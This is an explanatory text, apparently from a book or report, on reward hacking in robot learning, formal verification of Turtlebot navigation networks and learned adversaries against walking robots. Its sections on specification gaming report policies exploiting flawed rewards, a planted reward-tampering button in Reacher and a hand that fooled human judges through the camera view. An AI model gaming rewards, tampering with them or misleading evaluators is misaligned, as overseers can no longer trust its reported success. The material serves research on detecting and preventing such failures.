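Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under the reward used for training, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same quantity under the reward that the designer really wants. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

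$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement during training and makes the true result worse.

The brick reward is easy to classify. Let $\pi$ be a policy that stacks the bricks in one episode out of five and fails to pick anything up in the others. In a successful episode, it holds the brick for 40 steps and leaves the bricks stacked for the last 80, earning 90, so it averages 18 per episode. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that flips the brick and earns 32.5. Ignoring discounting, $\pi'$ earns more training reward than $\pi$, even though it never stacks the bricks.

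Skalse and colleagues also give an example of a flawed reward that is safe. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher never cleans fewer rooms in total, so the reward is unhackable. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

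This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and one policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic one day in ten. It averages 0.1 training reward and 1.1 rooms cleaned per day. A second policy cleans only the attic, two days in ten, and averages 0.2 on both measures, so it earns more training reward while doing far less cleaning.

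Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Small changes to a random policy can shift those frequencies in any direction, so if two rewards have genuinely different weights, some shifts will raise one expected reward and lower the other. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist, but a neural network with hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights can represent too many policies to check individually.

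By this definition, almost any reward a roboticist writes is hackable, including ANYmal's, which produced a usable trot. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, whether or not training will find it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. It starts from a training reward that correlates with the true one over the behaviour of some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

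$$J_2(\pi_1^*) < J_2(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_1^*$ maximises the training reward. This is closer to what a designer worries about, but it would probably pass the brick reward, since the best-paid policy stacks the bricks. The arm flipped its brick anyway, because training can settle on a policy well short of the maximum. Neither definition predicts what a particular training run will produce, so analysts have to examine the policy that came out of it.

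### Checks that expose an exploit

The easiest check is to record task success separately from reward. The policy that flips the brick averages a reward of 32.5. A policy that stacked the bricks in 36 per cent of episodes, earning 90 each time, and earned nothing in the rest would average almost the same, so analysts could not distinguish the two from a graph of average reward. A log of whether the bricks ended up stacked would show 0 per cent success for the first policy and 36 per cent for the second. Analysts should keep this log until training ends, because Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which true reward rose with the training reward at first, then suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept climbing.

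For the hand, the success log has to use information the human judges lacked, or it will contain the same mistakes. A second camera at the side would show the gap between hand and object. In a simulator, an analyst can also read the contact forces on the fingers. On a physical robot, the simplest test may be to raise the hand and see whether the object comes with it.

An exploit can go unnoticed even when the success log is accurate. Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster on an experiment in which agents learned to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the learned policies controlled them. The game's own program then took over and fought well, so a count of victories would not have revealed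 the problem.

Analysts should therefore watch some rollouts, starting with those that earned the most reward, since a successful exploit will be among them. Plotting each reward term separately also helps. For the flipped brick, the grasp term would stay at 0.25 while the force between fingers and brick was zero, which is inconsistent with the arm holding the brick.

Once analysts suspect an exploit, they can reproduce it with a short script instead of the learned policy. They could place the brick upside down in the simulator, park the arm out of reach and calculate the reward. If it is 0.25, the fault is in the reward, and retraining with a different algorithm would not fix it. For the hand, they could record a scripted hand hovering in front of the object, mix the clips with real grasps and ask people to choose between them. If people choose each about half the time, the camera view is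 inadequate. Designers can also run these scripts before training, on a list of odd positions such as a brick on its side or leaning against the other one, although this tests only the exploits that somebody has thought of.

### Newer cases

Dharna and colleagues collected several more anecdotes from robotics. In one, Batra and colleagues were looking for as many different gaits as possible in a simulated humanoid, and had removed the usual rule that ends a rollout when the torso drops too low. They classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that values near zero were impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. The rule had prevented behaviour that the reward alone did not discourage, so analysts should treat a change to it as a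 change to the task.

In another case, Dennis and colleagues used one learned policy to change the resistance in a simulated robot's joints while two other policies learned to control the robot. The first policy earned more reward when the gap in performance between the other two was larger. The researchers intended this to produce conditions that were difficult but manageable. Instead, the first policy applied strong forces to one learner and made the task easy for the other, which widened the gap without either learning much. The researchers did not fully establish how the first policy's behaviour came to depend on which learner it was facing.

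In a physical case from nuclear fusion, Degrave and colleagues trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller and retrained it successfully. The first version would have passed on both reward and logged task success, because neither included the requirement that the controller not damage the reactor.

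### A planted flaw in a simulated arm

Researchers can plant a flaw in a reward to measure how reliably training finds it, which anecdotes rarely show. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) did this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* with Reacher, a standard simulated arm that has to bring its tip to a target. The target moves to a random place for each 50-step episode. The ordinary reward subtracts the distance to the target and the joint effort, so a perfect episode would score 0.

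The researchers added a small region that gives a single bonus of 50 if the tip stays inside it for 15 steps in a row. The region is in the same place in every episode. It imitates a button that a robot could hold down to corrupt its own reward, a form of specification gaming called reward tampering. The bonus is larger than the reward for a perfect episode, but collecting it takes at least 30 per cent of the available time. The researchers excluded the bonus when they logged true performance.

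An arm that moves at random is very unlikely to stay in the region for 15 steps. It usually discovers the button by doing the task well when the target happens to lie inside the region. After that, it can earn the bonus in every episode, wherever the target is. Opryshko and colleagues trained each agent ten times from different random starts. They report that TD3, a standard learning algorithm, "consistently discovers the hack" once a target has fallen in the region, but they do not give a percentage. In this experiment, a better policy was more likely to find the flaw, so the absence of the hack early in training would have been poor evidence that the finished policy was free of it.

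They also tested a safeguard. It learns a model of the reward and flags experiences with much higher or lower reward than the model predicts. It then trains one copy of the agent with each flagged experience and one without, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores worse by the agent's existing estimates. On Reacher, this filtered out the tampering and kept true performance close to that of an agent trained without the bonus. Training took 135 minutes instead of 75.

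However, a much simpler method did equally well on Reacher. The researchers fitted a reward model to data from random movements, froze it, and trained the policy on its predictions. The random data contained no bonus, so the model did not learn to predict it. Both methods depend on starting data that does not contain the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard may fail when the reward model has already learned a badly designed shaping reward. The grasping bonus for a flipped brick is such a reward, and an arm moving at random might well earn it by knocking a brick over.

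### Design bugs or a general tendency

Designers could fix each of these cases separately, for example with a different reference point, better depth cues or fewer coils. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to errors in how designers specify the task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm, which would make the flipped brick an ordinary bug in the specification.

The same authors expect the problem to become harder as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find solutions that a weaker one misses. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the video game NetHack that achieved 40 per cent success on a task where earlier methods had often failed, but did so through a loophole that none of them had found. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel after researchers improved the optimisation, and cartwheeled so well that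 it broke the simulator. Dharna and colleagues conclude that most reward functions have exploitable loopholes and that designers should distrust these functions even after extensive testing.

The evidence for "most" is weak. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because they were surprising, and nobody has counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which training exploited the reward in five of nine settings, but Pan and colleagues, who ran it, had written those flawed rewards on purpose. The Reacher flaw was also deliberate. These experiments measure how often training exploits an existing flaw, not how often designers leave one.

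The results suggest that a flaw in the reward that training can reach is generally likely to affect the policy, because training tests far more behaviours than a designer can imagine and keeps whatever earns reward. This can happen without the policy representing what the designer wanted. The hand would have ended up in front of the camera simply because people preferred the clips where it was there, although Dharna and colleagues write that the case shows a model shaping "deceptively" what a person sees.

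The second quantity is still unknown, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to release a policy. Researchers could estimate it by training policies on the finished rewards from published robot tasks, with longer runs and stronger algorithms, and counting how often task success falls while reward rises.

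## Formal checks on 780 navigation policies

Formal verification mathematically searches every input in a stated range, not only those that came up in test runs, and either finds one that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used it to compare 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. All had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of runs during training, so success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another. Verification found that all but two violated at least one of the properties checked.

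### The robot and its policies

The robot, a Turtlebot 3, measures less than 20 centimetres in every direction and has to reach a target without a map. At each step, its policy receives nine numbers. Seven are distances measured by laser beams 30 degrees apart, which cover the half-circle in front of the robot up to a range of one metre. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The robot can drive forward 5 centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right on the spot. The policy computes a score for each of these three actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

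The network has two hidden layers of 16 units between the inputs and the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. The network has only 483 adjustable numbers. Earlier policies for this task had layers of 64 units, but Amir and colleagues found that layers of 16 did about as well and were quicker to verify.

The reward at each step was

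$$R_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target. The policy earned a further 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle, so the reward did penalise the main failure that the researchers later looked for.

The researchers trained policies with three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce directly makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. PPO, which was also used to train ANYmal, does something similar but limits the size of each adjustment. For each algorithm, the researchers used 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, saved after different amounts of training. The resulting 780 policies form 156 families, whose members probably resemble each other. Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose partly at random,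 but for verification the researchers made every policy take its highest-scoring action.

### How a verification query works

A query consists of a precondition $P$, which sets the range of inputs, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes the outputs to look for. To check a property, the analyst writes its opposite as $Q$. The verifier then searches for an input $x$ to the network $N$ such that

$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)).$$

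If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT (short for satisfiable) and gives the input as a counterexample. If none exists, it returns UNSAT, which means the property holds for every input in the range.

A toy example with a single input shows how this works. Let $d$ be the distance to an obstacle in metres, and let an invented policy compute two scores:

$$\text{FORWARD} = \text{ReLU}(2d - 0.2), \qquad \text{TURN} = \text{ReLU}(0.5 - d).$$

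The policy should never drive forward when the obstacle is within 0.18 metres. The precondition is therefore $0 \le d \le 0.18$, and the postcondition is that FORWARD is at least as large as TURN. Over this range, FORWARD is at most 0.16 and TURN is at least 0.32, so the query is UNSAT and the policy meets the requirement at every distance in the range.

If −0.2 is changed to +0.1, then at $d = 0.18$ FORWARD is 0.46 and TURN is 0.32, so the query is SAT, with $d = 0.18$ as a counterexample. The modified policy wrongly selects FORWARD only above about 0.133 metres, so a tester who tried obstacles at 5 and 10 centimetres would have seen the robot turn both times.

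Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU unit can be off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its sum through, and every added unit doubles the number of possible combinations. With 32 units, there are about 4.3 billion. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a linear function and the query becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Verifiers avoid checking most combinations by calculating bounds, as in the toy example, which often show that a unit can only be on or only be off in the given range. They then try both states for the remaining units. Marabou, the program that Amir and colleagues used, combines these techniques. The problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

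### Queries about collisions, loops and caution

The researchers wrote three collision queries, for an obstacle straight ahead, 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. The beam pointing at the obstacle reads between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres, measured from the centre of the robot. The other six beams can read anything from 20 centimetres to a metre, so the robot has room to turn. The target can be in any direction. The verifier looks for readings in these ranges that give driving forward the highest score, which would cause a collision within two steps.

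Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forward score exceeded every other score by a margin larger than the gap between the best and second-best scores in 75 per cent of ordinary decisions. They calculated this margin separately for each algorithm because the algorithms produce scores on different scales. But the robot acts on the highest score even when the difference is small, so an UNSAT result in this study rules out only violations that exceed this margin, and more policies may be flawed than the results show.

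The other three queries check for endless turning. A robot that turns right, then left, then right again will never reach its target, and neither will one that keeps turning in a circle. These queries cover several decisions in a row, so the verifier needs a description of how the readings change from one step to the next. Without a map, it could consider cases in which an obstacle appears at one step and disappears at the next.

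The researchers solved this with a sliding window. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighbouring beams. If the beams read $(l_1, l_2, \ldots, l_7)$ from left to right and the robot turns right, the next readings are $(l_2, l_3, \ldots, l_8)$. Six readings shift by one place, and only $l_8$ is new. After 12 turns in the same direction, the robot faces the way it started and every reading repeats. The policy has no memory, so the robot will repeat the same 12 turns forever if nothing around it moves. A 12-step query contains 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLU units in total.

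A policy can avoid every collision by staying too far from obstacles, but this makes its routes longer and can prevent it from reaching a target near a wall. Amir and colleagues therefore measured the shortest distance from an obstacle at which each policy would still drive forward. They restricted the verifier to cases where the obstacle straight ahead was beyond a certain distance, checked whether the policy could choose to advance, and halved the range of possible distances after each answer. Seven queries are enough to search between 18 centimetres and a metre to a precision of one centimetre. In the toy example, the original policy would advance at distances above 0.233 metres and the modified one at distances above 0.133 metres.

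### Large differences behind similar success rates

The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 for each algorithm, in which the verifier found a violation. Some of the 12-step queries did not finish within the 12-hour limit, so the last two rows also give the number that finished.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
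| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one collision | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left circle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right circle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated a collision property. PPO produced 24 of the other 28, and Reinforce produced four. All but two of these 28 violated a loop property, so 778 policies had at least one violation. The two with no violations both came from PPO.

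PPO produced the fewest collision violations, but about nine in ten of its policies still had at least one. Its policies were more likely than those from Reinforce to get stuck alternating between right and left, so the best algorithm depends on which failure matters most. Of the Reinforce policies, 120 could get stuck turning right but only five could get stuck turning left, although the reward favours neither direction. Success rates would not have revealed this strong bias.

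The comparison of endless circles is less reliable. Amir and colleagues report that 9.6 per cent of all queries ran out of time, but these were all 12-step queries and made up about 29 per cent of that type. Fewer than half of the 12-step DDQN queries finished. The researchers calculate that 44.8 per cent of the DDQN queries that finished found a circle, compared with 12.4 per cent for PPO, but the unfinished queries could change both figures considerably.

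The two remaining policies also behaved differently, although both satisfied all six properties. One would advance towards an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other never advanced towards one closer than 0.88 metres. A developer whose robot must drive through narrow corridors would probably want the first.

Further training sometimes introduced endless circling into a policy that had been free of it. Amir and colleagues compared earlier and later policies from the same seed and found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. PPO was probably more stable because it limits how much a policy changes between rounds. A developer who verifies a policy and then trains it further should verify it again, even if its success rate has gone up.

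### Cheaper searches and the real robot

Verification is slow, so the researchers compared it with a gradient attack, a faster method that starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most raises the score of the wrong action. On the three collision properties, the attack found violations in 1,421 of the 2,340 cases and verification found them in 2,126. Of the 919 cases where the attack found no violation, 705, or about three in four, had one.

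The attack was fairly weak, however. It ran once, from the middle of the allowed range, and took 40 steps of 0.01. The target's angle, scaled from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and could move by at most 0.4, so the attack never tried angles below 0.1 or above 0.9. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems whose designers ran a similar attack from 1,000 starting points. A stronger attack would probably have found many of the missing violations, but neither it nor a trained adversary (a second policy that learns to make the first one fail) could have proved any of the 214 UNSAT results.

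Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and report that those that verification had marked as flawed did behave badly. Their brief description of these tests does not give the number of policies or runs, so the tests show that some counterexamples are real but not what share.

Testing a counterexample on the physical robot checks the query, since the policy's response to the counterexample's readings is already certain. The query is valid only if obstacles can produce those readings and driving forward would cause a collision. A wrong measurement of the robot's body could make a correct proof irrelevant, much as an error in simulated physics could.

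### What a counterexample leaves open

A counterexample proves that a bad input exists, but not that the robot will meet that input often, or at all. This explains how 96 per cent of the policies could violate a collision property even though all had high success rates.

The collision queries cover both ordinary and very unusual situations. They allow the readings that a flat wall 18 centimetres ahead would give, which are 18 centimetres on the central beam and about 21 on the beams either side. They also allow the other six readings to alternate between 20 centimetres and a metre, which few rooms would produce. A violation in front of a flat wall would be far more worrying than one that needs such a room, but both count as SAT.

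The policy's actions also affect which inputs it receives, because it runs in a closed loop. A policy that turns away from obstacles at half a metre may never get close enough to receive the sensor readings that would make it act unsafely. It could still receive them if someone switched the robot on beside a wall or stepped in front of it.

These points justify examining counterexamples before rejecting a policy, but not ignoring them, because a developer can rarely be sure which inputs a robot will meet over several years of use. When only two of 780 candidates pass, choosing one of them also takes little effort.

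An UNSAT result has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the property that someone wrote down. At 18.5 centimetres from the robot, neighbouring beams are almost 10 centimetres apart. A table leg could stand between them, in the robot's path, without changing any of the seven readings. None of the six properties covers this case, and a policy with those inputs could avoid the leg only by luck.

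Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier studies typically relied on three to five handwritten properties and could miss unsafe situations outside them. Their method adds a property whenever the robot collides during training. Each property covers a small range around the readings just before the collision and forbids the action that caused it. The method then merges similar properties. This is useful for robots whose dangerous states are hard to describe by hand, such as legged robots, but it can only record kinds of collision that happened in training.

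### Counting unsafe inputs

An analyst can get more than a yes or no by measuring how much of the input range is unsafe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as

$$\text{VR} = \frac{|\{x : P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))\}|}{|\{x : P(x)\}|},$$

the number of inputs that violate the property divided by the number that the precondition allows. (They treat inputs as having a fixed number of decimal places, so that they can be counted.)

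Their exact method runs two queries on the whole range, one for a violating input and one for a safe input. If the range contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the queries on each part. In the modified toy example, every distance from 0 to 0.09 metres is safe and every distance from 0.135 to 0.18 is unsafe. The quarter between 0.09 and 0.135 contains both safe and unsafe distances, so after two cuts the violation rate must lie between 25 and 50 per cent. Further cuts narrow this to about 26 per cent.

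The exact count takes much longer with more inputs. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples violating inputs, cuts the input range so that about half of the sample falls on each side, and keeps one side at random. After $s$ cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, which the method multiplies by $2^s$ to estimate the total. A cut may split the full set of violating inputs unevenly, so a single estimate can be far too high or too low. But each violating input has exactly a $1/2^s$ chance of being in the final piece, so the estimate is right on average.

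To turn this into a guaranteed lower bound, the method divides each estimate by $2^\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small positive number. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with a probability of at most $1/k$, so the reduced estimate is too high with a probability of at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method then repeats everything $t$ times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all $t$ are. The probability of that is at most

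$$2^{-\beta t}.$$

With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, this is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent. Running the method on safe inputs instead gives an upper bound in the same way.

They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that recommend turns to prevent aircraft from colliding. One standard property fails on 34 of the networks. For one of those 34, the method put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent after four hours. The researchers suggest using such figures to choose the safest network, but the intervals they report for five of the networks all overlap, so they do not rank the five by safety.

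Simple random sampling is much faster than formal counting. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) estimated violation rates for ten Turtlebot policies taken from different points in training. A formal count gave an average of 76.53 per cent and took over two and a half minutes. Sampling 100 inputs gave 76.00 per cent in about a twentieth of a second. The formal count adds little when rates are this high, but it matters more for rare violations, because the 3/n bound also limits what sampling can establish.

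Both methods give every allowed input the same weight, but a robot meets some inputs far more often than others. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability density of meeting input $x$ in use, the probability of an unsafe decision is

$$p = \int_{\text{unsafe}} \rho(x)\,dx,$$

which generally equals the violation rate only if $\rho$ is uniform over the allowed range. The difference can be enormous. Suppose that a robot with the modified toy policy approaches an obstacle from a metre or so away, in steps of 5 centimetres. It will keep driving until it is within 0.133 metres, and in about 93 per cent of approaches it will stop at least once between 0.133 and 0.18 metres and make a forbidden move. A second policy might drive forward below 0.05 metres but turn away at every distance from there to half a metre. Its violation rate is 28 per cent, slightly higher than the first policy's 26, but a robot approaching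 from a distance would never make a forbidden move.

An analyst can reduce this problem by measuring violations around the states that a robot visits. Marchesini and colleagues did this in a simulated arena that was new to their policies, sampling only when the robot was in a situation that the properties describe. The four training methods they compared ranked the same by violations as by collisions. Four methods are too few to show how closely the two are related, but the result suggests that violation counts can be informative when they reflect where the robot goes.

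### What verification can reach in 2026

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the best-developed tools check one decision at a time. It compares tools on small networks without memory, trained on tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. As the number of queries grew, methods that calculate bounds on the outputs generally handled these networks better than exact solvers. Exact maps of the unsafe region still take a long time to compute. One took 6,352 seconds for an aircraft task, while approximate methods covered about 90 per cent of the region in 13 seconds or less.

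The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of the network sizes that researchers now try to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Networks that certify the safety of control systems have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool solved its queries.

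The difficulty of verification depends as much on the range of inputs as on the size of the network. The VGG16 queries cover changes to pixels in particular images, sometimes just one pixel, whereas a collision query for the Turtlebot covers every target direction and almost every combination of distances. A walking policy such as ANYmal's is much smaller than VGG16, but proving that it never chooses a dangerous action in any posture on any terrain may be much harder than proving that a few changed pixels do not affect one classification. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) deliberately uses small networks because larger ones take more computation to verify, and notes that existing work concentrates on tasks with few inputs.

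Longer horizons are a more serious difficulty. The survey by Marzari and colleagues found no standard set of multi-step test problems and describes scalability as the main obstacle. A verifier that tracks a robot over time usually calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the robot could reach. The region also includes some states the robot cannot reach, and this excess grows at each step until the region overlaps with unsafe states and the check is inconclusive. The Turtlebot's 12-step queries avoided this only because a robot turning on the spot sees the same surroundings from a new angle, and they still often took hours. For a walking robot that makes fifty decisions a second, 12 decisions would cover about a quarter of a second.

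Some researchers look for a function $V$ of the robot's state and a threshold $c$ such that every unsafe state has $V > c$. They then prove that one step from any state with $V \le c$ always leads to another state with $V \le c$. A robot that starts with $V \le c$ therefore stays safe forever, so they don't have to follow it step by step. The proof requires a mathematical model of how the robot moves. In one of the competition's test problems, the model of a flying drone's physics is a small neural network. The proof applies only to the model, so the sim-to-real gap remains.

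Policies with memory add another difficulty, because a verifier has to check only hidden states that some real sequence of observations could produce. If it includes others, it may return counterexamples that could never happen. The survey describes finding the right set of hidden states as an open problem.

The survey also lists transformers, the type of network used in most VLAs, as an open challenge. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have about 70,000 parameters each, while GR00T N1.6, the VLA that Kim tested on grasping, has about 40,000 times as many. The competition's queries for the two transformers allow each colour value in an image to change by at most 1/255 of its full range.

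## A learned adversary makes a robust walking robot fall

The controllers that take legged robots over rubble often have a memory and hundreds of inputs, so current verifiers cannot handle them. Analysts can still search for failures by training an adversary, a second policy that earns reward when the policy under test (the victim) fails. Because the victim's weights stay fixed, it can be treated as part of the adversary's simulated environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO can then train the adversary without access to those weights.

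### Opponents that win without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this on games between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The runner came from earlier research, where the two sides trained against each other for hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many. It earned reward for a win and lost reward for a defeat or a draw.

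The original blocker won 47 per cent of games against this runner. The adversary won 86 per cent and never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

The runner's observations include the positions of its opponent's joints. To find out whether this information caused the falls, the researchers replaced it with constant values typical of the start of a game, so that the runner could no longer see what its opponent was doing. With this change, the runner beat the same adversary in 99 per cent of games but did worse against the original blocker, which won 78 per cent instead of 47. The runner therefore relied on its opponent's joint positions in normal play, and the adversary won by moving into positions that made the runner act badly.

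An opponent that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1 per cent of games, so the adversary's postures must have affected the robot in some more specific way than by being unfamiliar.

The researchers then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10 per cent. But a new adversary trained against this runner won at least as often as the first had originally. It used a different tactic, lying where the runner would trip over it.

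These games took place only in simulation, and few working robots face an opponent. But working robots do have to handle wrong sensor estimates, sudden commands and pushes, and an adversary can learn to control those instead.

### Three ways to disturb ANYmal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against two controllers for ANYmal. The simpler one was Rudin and colleagues' controller without its ground measurements. The other was part of the winning team's system in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. It is a recurrent network that takes 341 numbers as input, 208 of them measurements of ground height. Its developers trained it to withstand sensor noise and pushes, and it rarely fails in the field.

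Against the competition controller, the adversary had three channels, meaning three kinds of quantity that it could change.

| Channel | What the adversary changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Requested speed forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commands | Requested turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s, about 29° a second |
| Orientation error | The robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° each |
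| Pushes | Forces on the feet, imitating stumbles and slips | ±15 N |

A force of 15 newtons is about 3 per cent of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit in each 0.02-second time step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The researchers did not perturb the joint angles because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

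Limits like these are necessary because a failure in simulation is easy to produce and may mean nothing. A push of 10,000 newtons would topple any robot of this size. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a subtler case, an attempt to adjust a simulator to reproduce the falls of the humanoid robot Digit when it walked backwards. The procedure could easily make the simulated robot fall through changes that had no physical meaning, and an adversary without limits could do the same.

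### The adversary's reward

At each step before the robot fails, the adversary receives

$$r_t = -1 + c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right).$$

The −1 penalises the adversary for every step the robot survives, so an early fall is better for it than a late one. The other terms give the adversary something to learn from before it has caused its first fall. The quantity $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, while $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body is rolling and pitching. The last term counts any torque $\tau_j$ above the limit for joint $j$. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the terms.

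A simpler choice would be to give the adversary the negative of the controller's own reward, which makes the contest zero-sum, so one side gains whatever the other loses. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the adversary never made the robot fall. Suppose that a robot walking badly receives a reward of −0.5 per step and that a fall ends the rollout. The adversary then gains 50 from 100 steps of bad walking and nothing more after a fall, so it does best by keeping the robot upright. In another case of specification gaming, the zero-sum adversary did much the same, making ANYmal track its commands poorly and use large torques.

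The adversary also failed without the survival penalty. Removing the terms for tipping and shaking, or the term for torque, only slowed training, which took 650 or 720 rounds instead of 240. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) nevertheless uses the zero-sum reward against a simulated ANYmal, to avoid hand-designed terms. That choice is reasonable for measuring how far performance can drop, but a reward for causing falls is better suited to finding them.

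With the reward alone, the adversary also learned to switch its outputs rapidly between their extremes. Real sensor errors seldom do this, so Shi and colleagues added a smoothness penalty. If an adversary has weight matrices $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ and ReLU units, then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ its outputs satisfy

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|_\infty \le \left(\prod_i \|W_i\|_\infty\right) \|x - y\|_\infty.$$

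For the vectors, the norm is the largest change in any single number. For a matrix, it is the largest sum of the absolute weights feeding one unit. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9, so when no input changes by more than 0.01, no output can change by more than 0.09. The researchers subtracted a multiple of this product from the training objective. The robot's state changes only slightly from one step to the next, so a small product forces the attack to change gradually.

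### A simple controller that passed every push test

The first experiments used the simpler controller, with the robot walking forwards at 0.4 metres a second on flat simulated ground. Here the adversary could only push the robot's body horizontally, with up to 100 newtons along each axis.

Shi and colleagues compared the learned adversary with four standard push tests under the same limits: a constant push of random size and direction, a new random push every two seconds, a push of maximum strength in a new direction every two seconds, and a single random shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time.

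The 3/n bound probably holds for pushes drawn in those four ways, but the standard tests choose each push regardless of what the robot is doing. The adversary chose a new push at every control step based on the robot's current posture, so it could push hardest when the robot was least able to recover.

The first adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. The researchers trained the controller further against its attacks, then trained a new adversary that could push either way. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side the first adversary could not use.

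They also trained a new controller with random pushes that came only from roughly in front or behind, so it was weak against pushes from either side. The first adversary exploited one side, and after a round of further training, a second adversary exploited the other. The robot resisted pushes from both sides well only after a second round of training. An adversary tends to settle on the easiest weakness, so fixing that weakness may expose the next one.

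### Can people find the same weaknesses?

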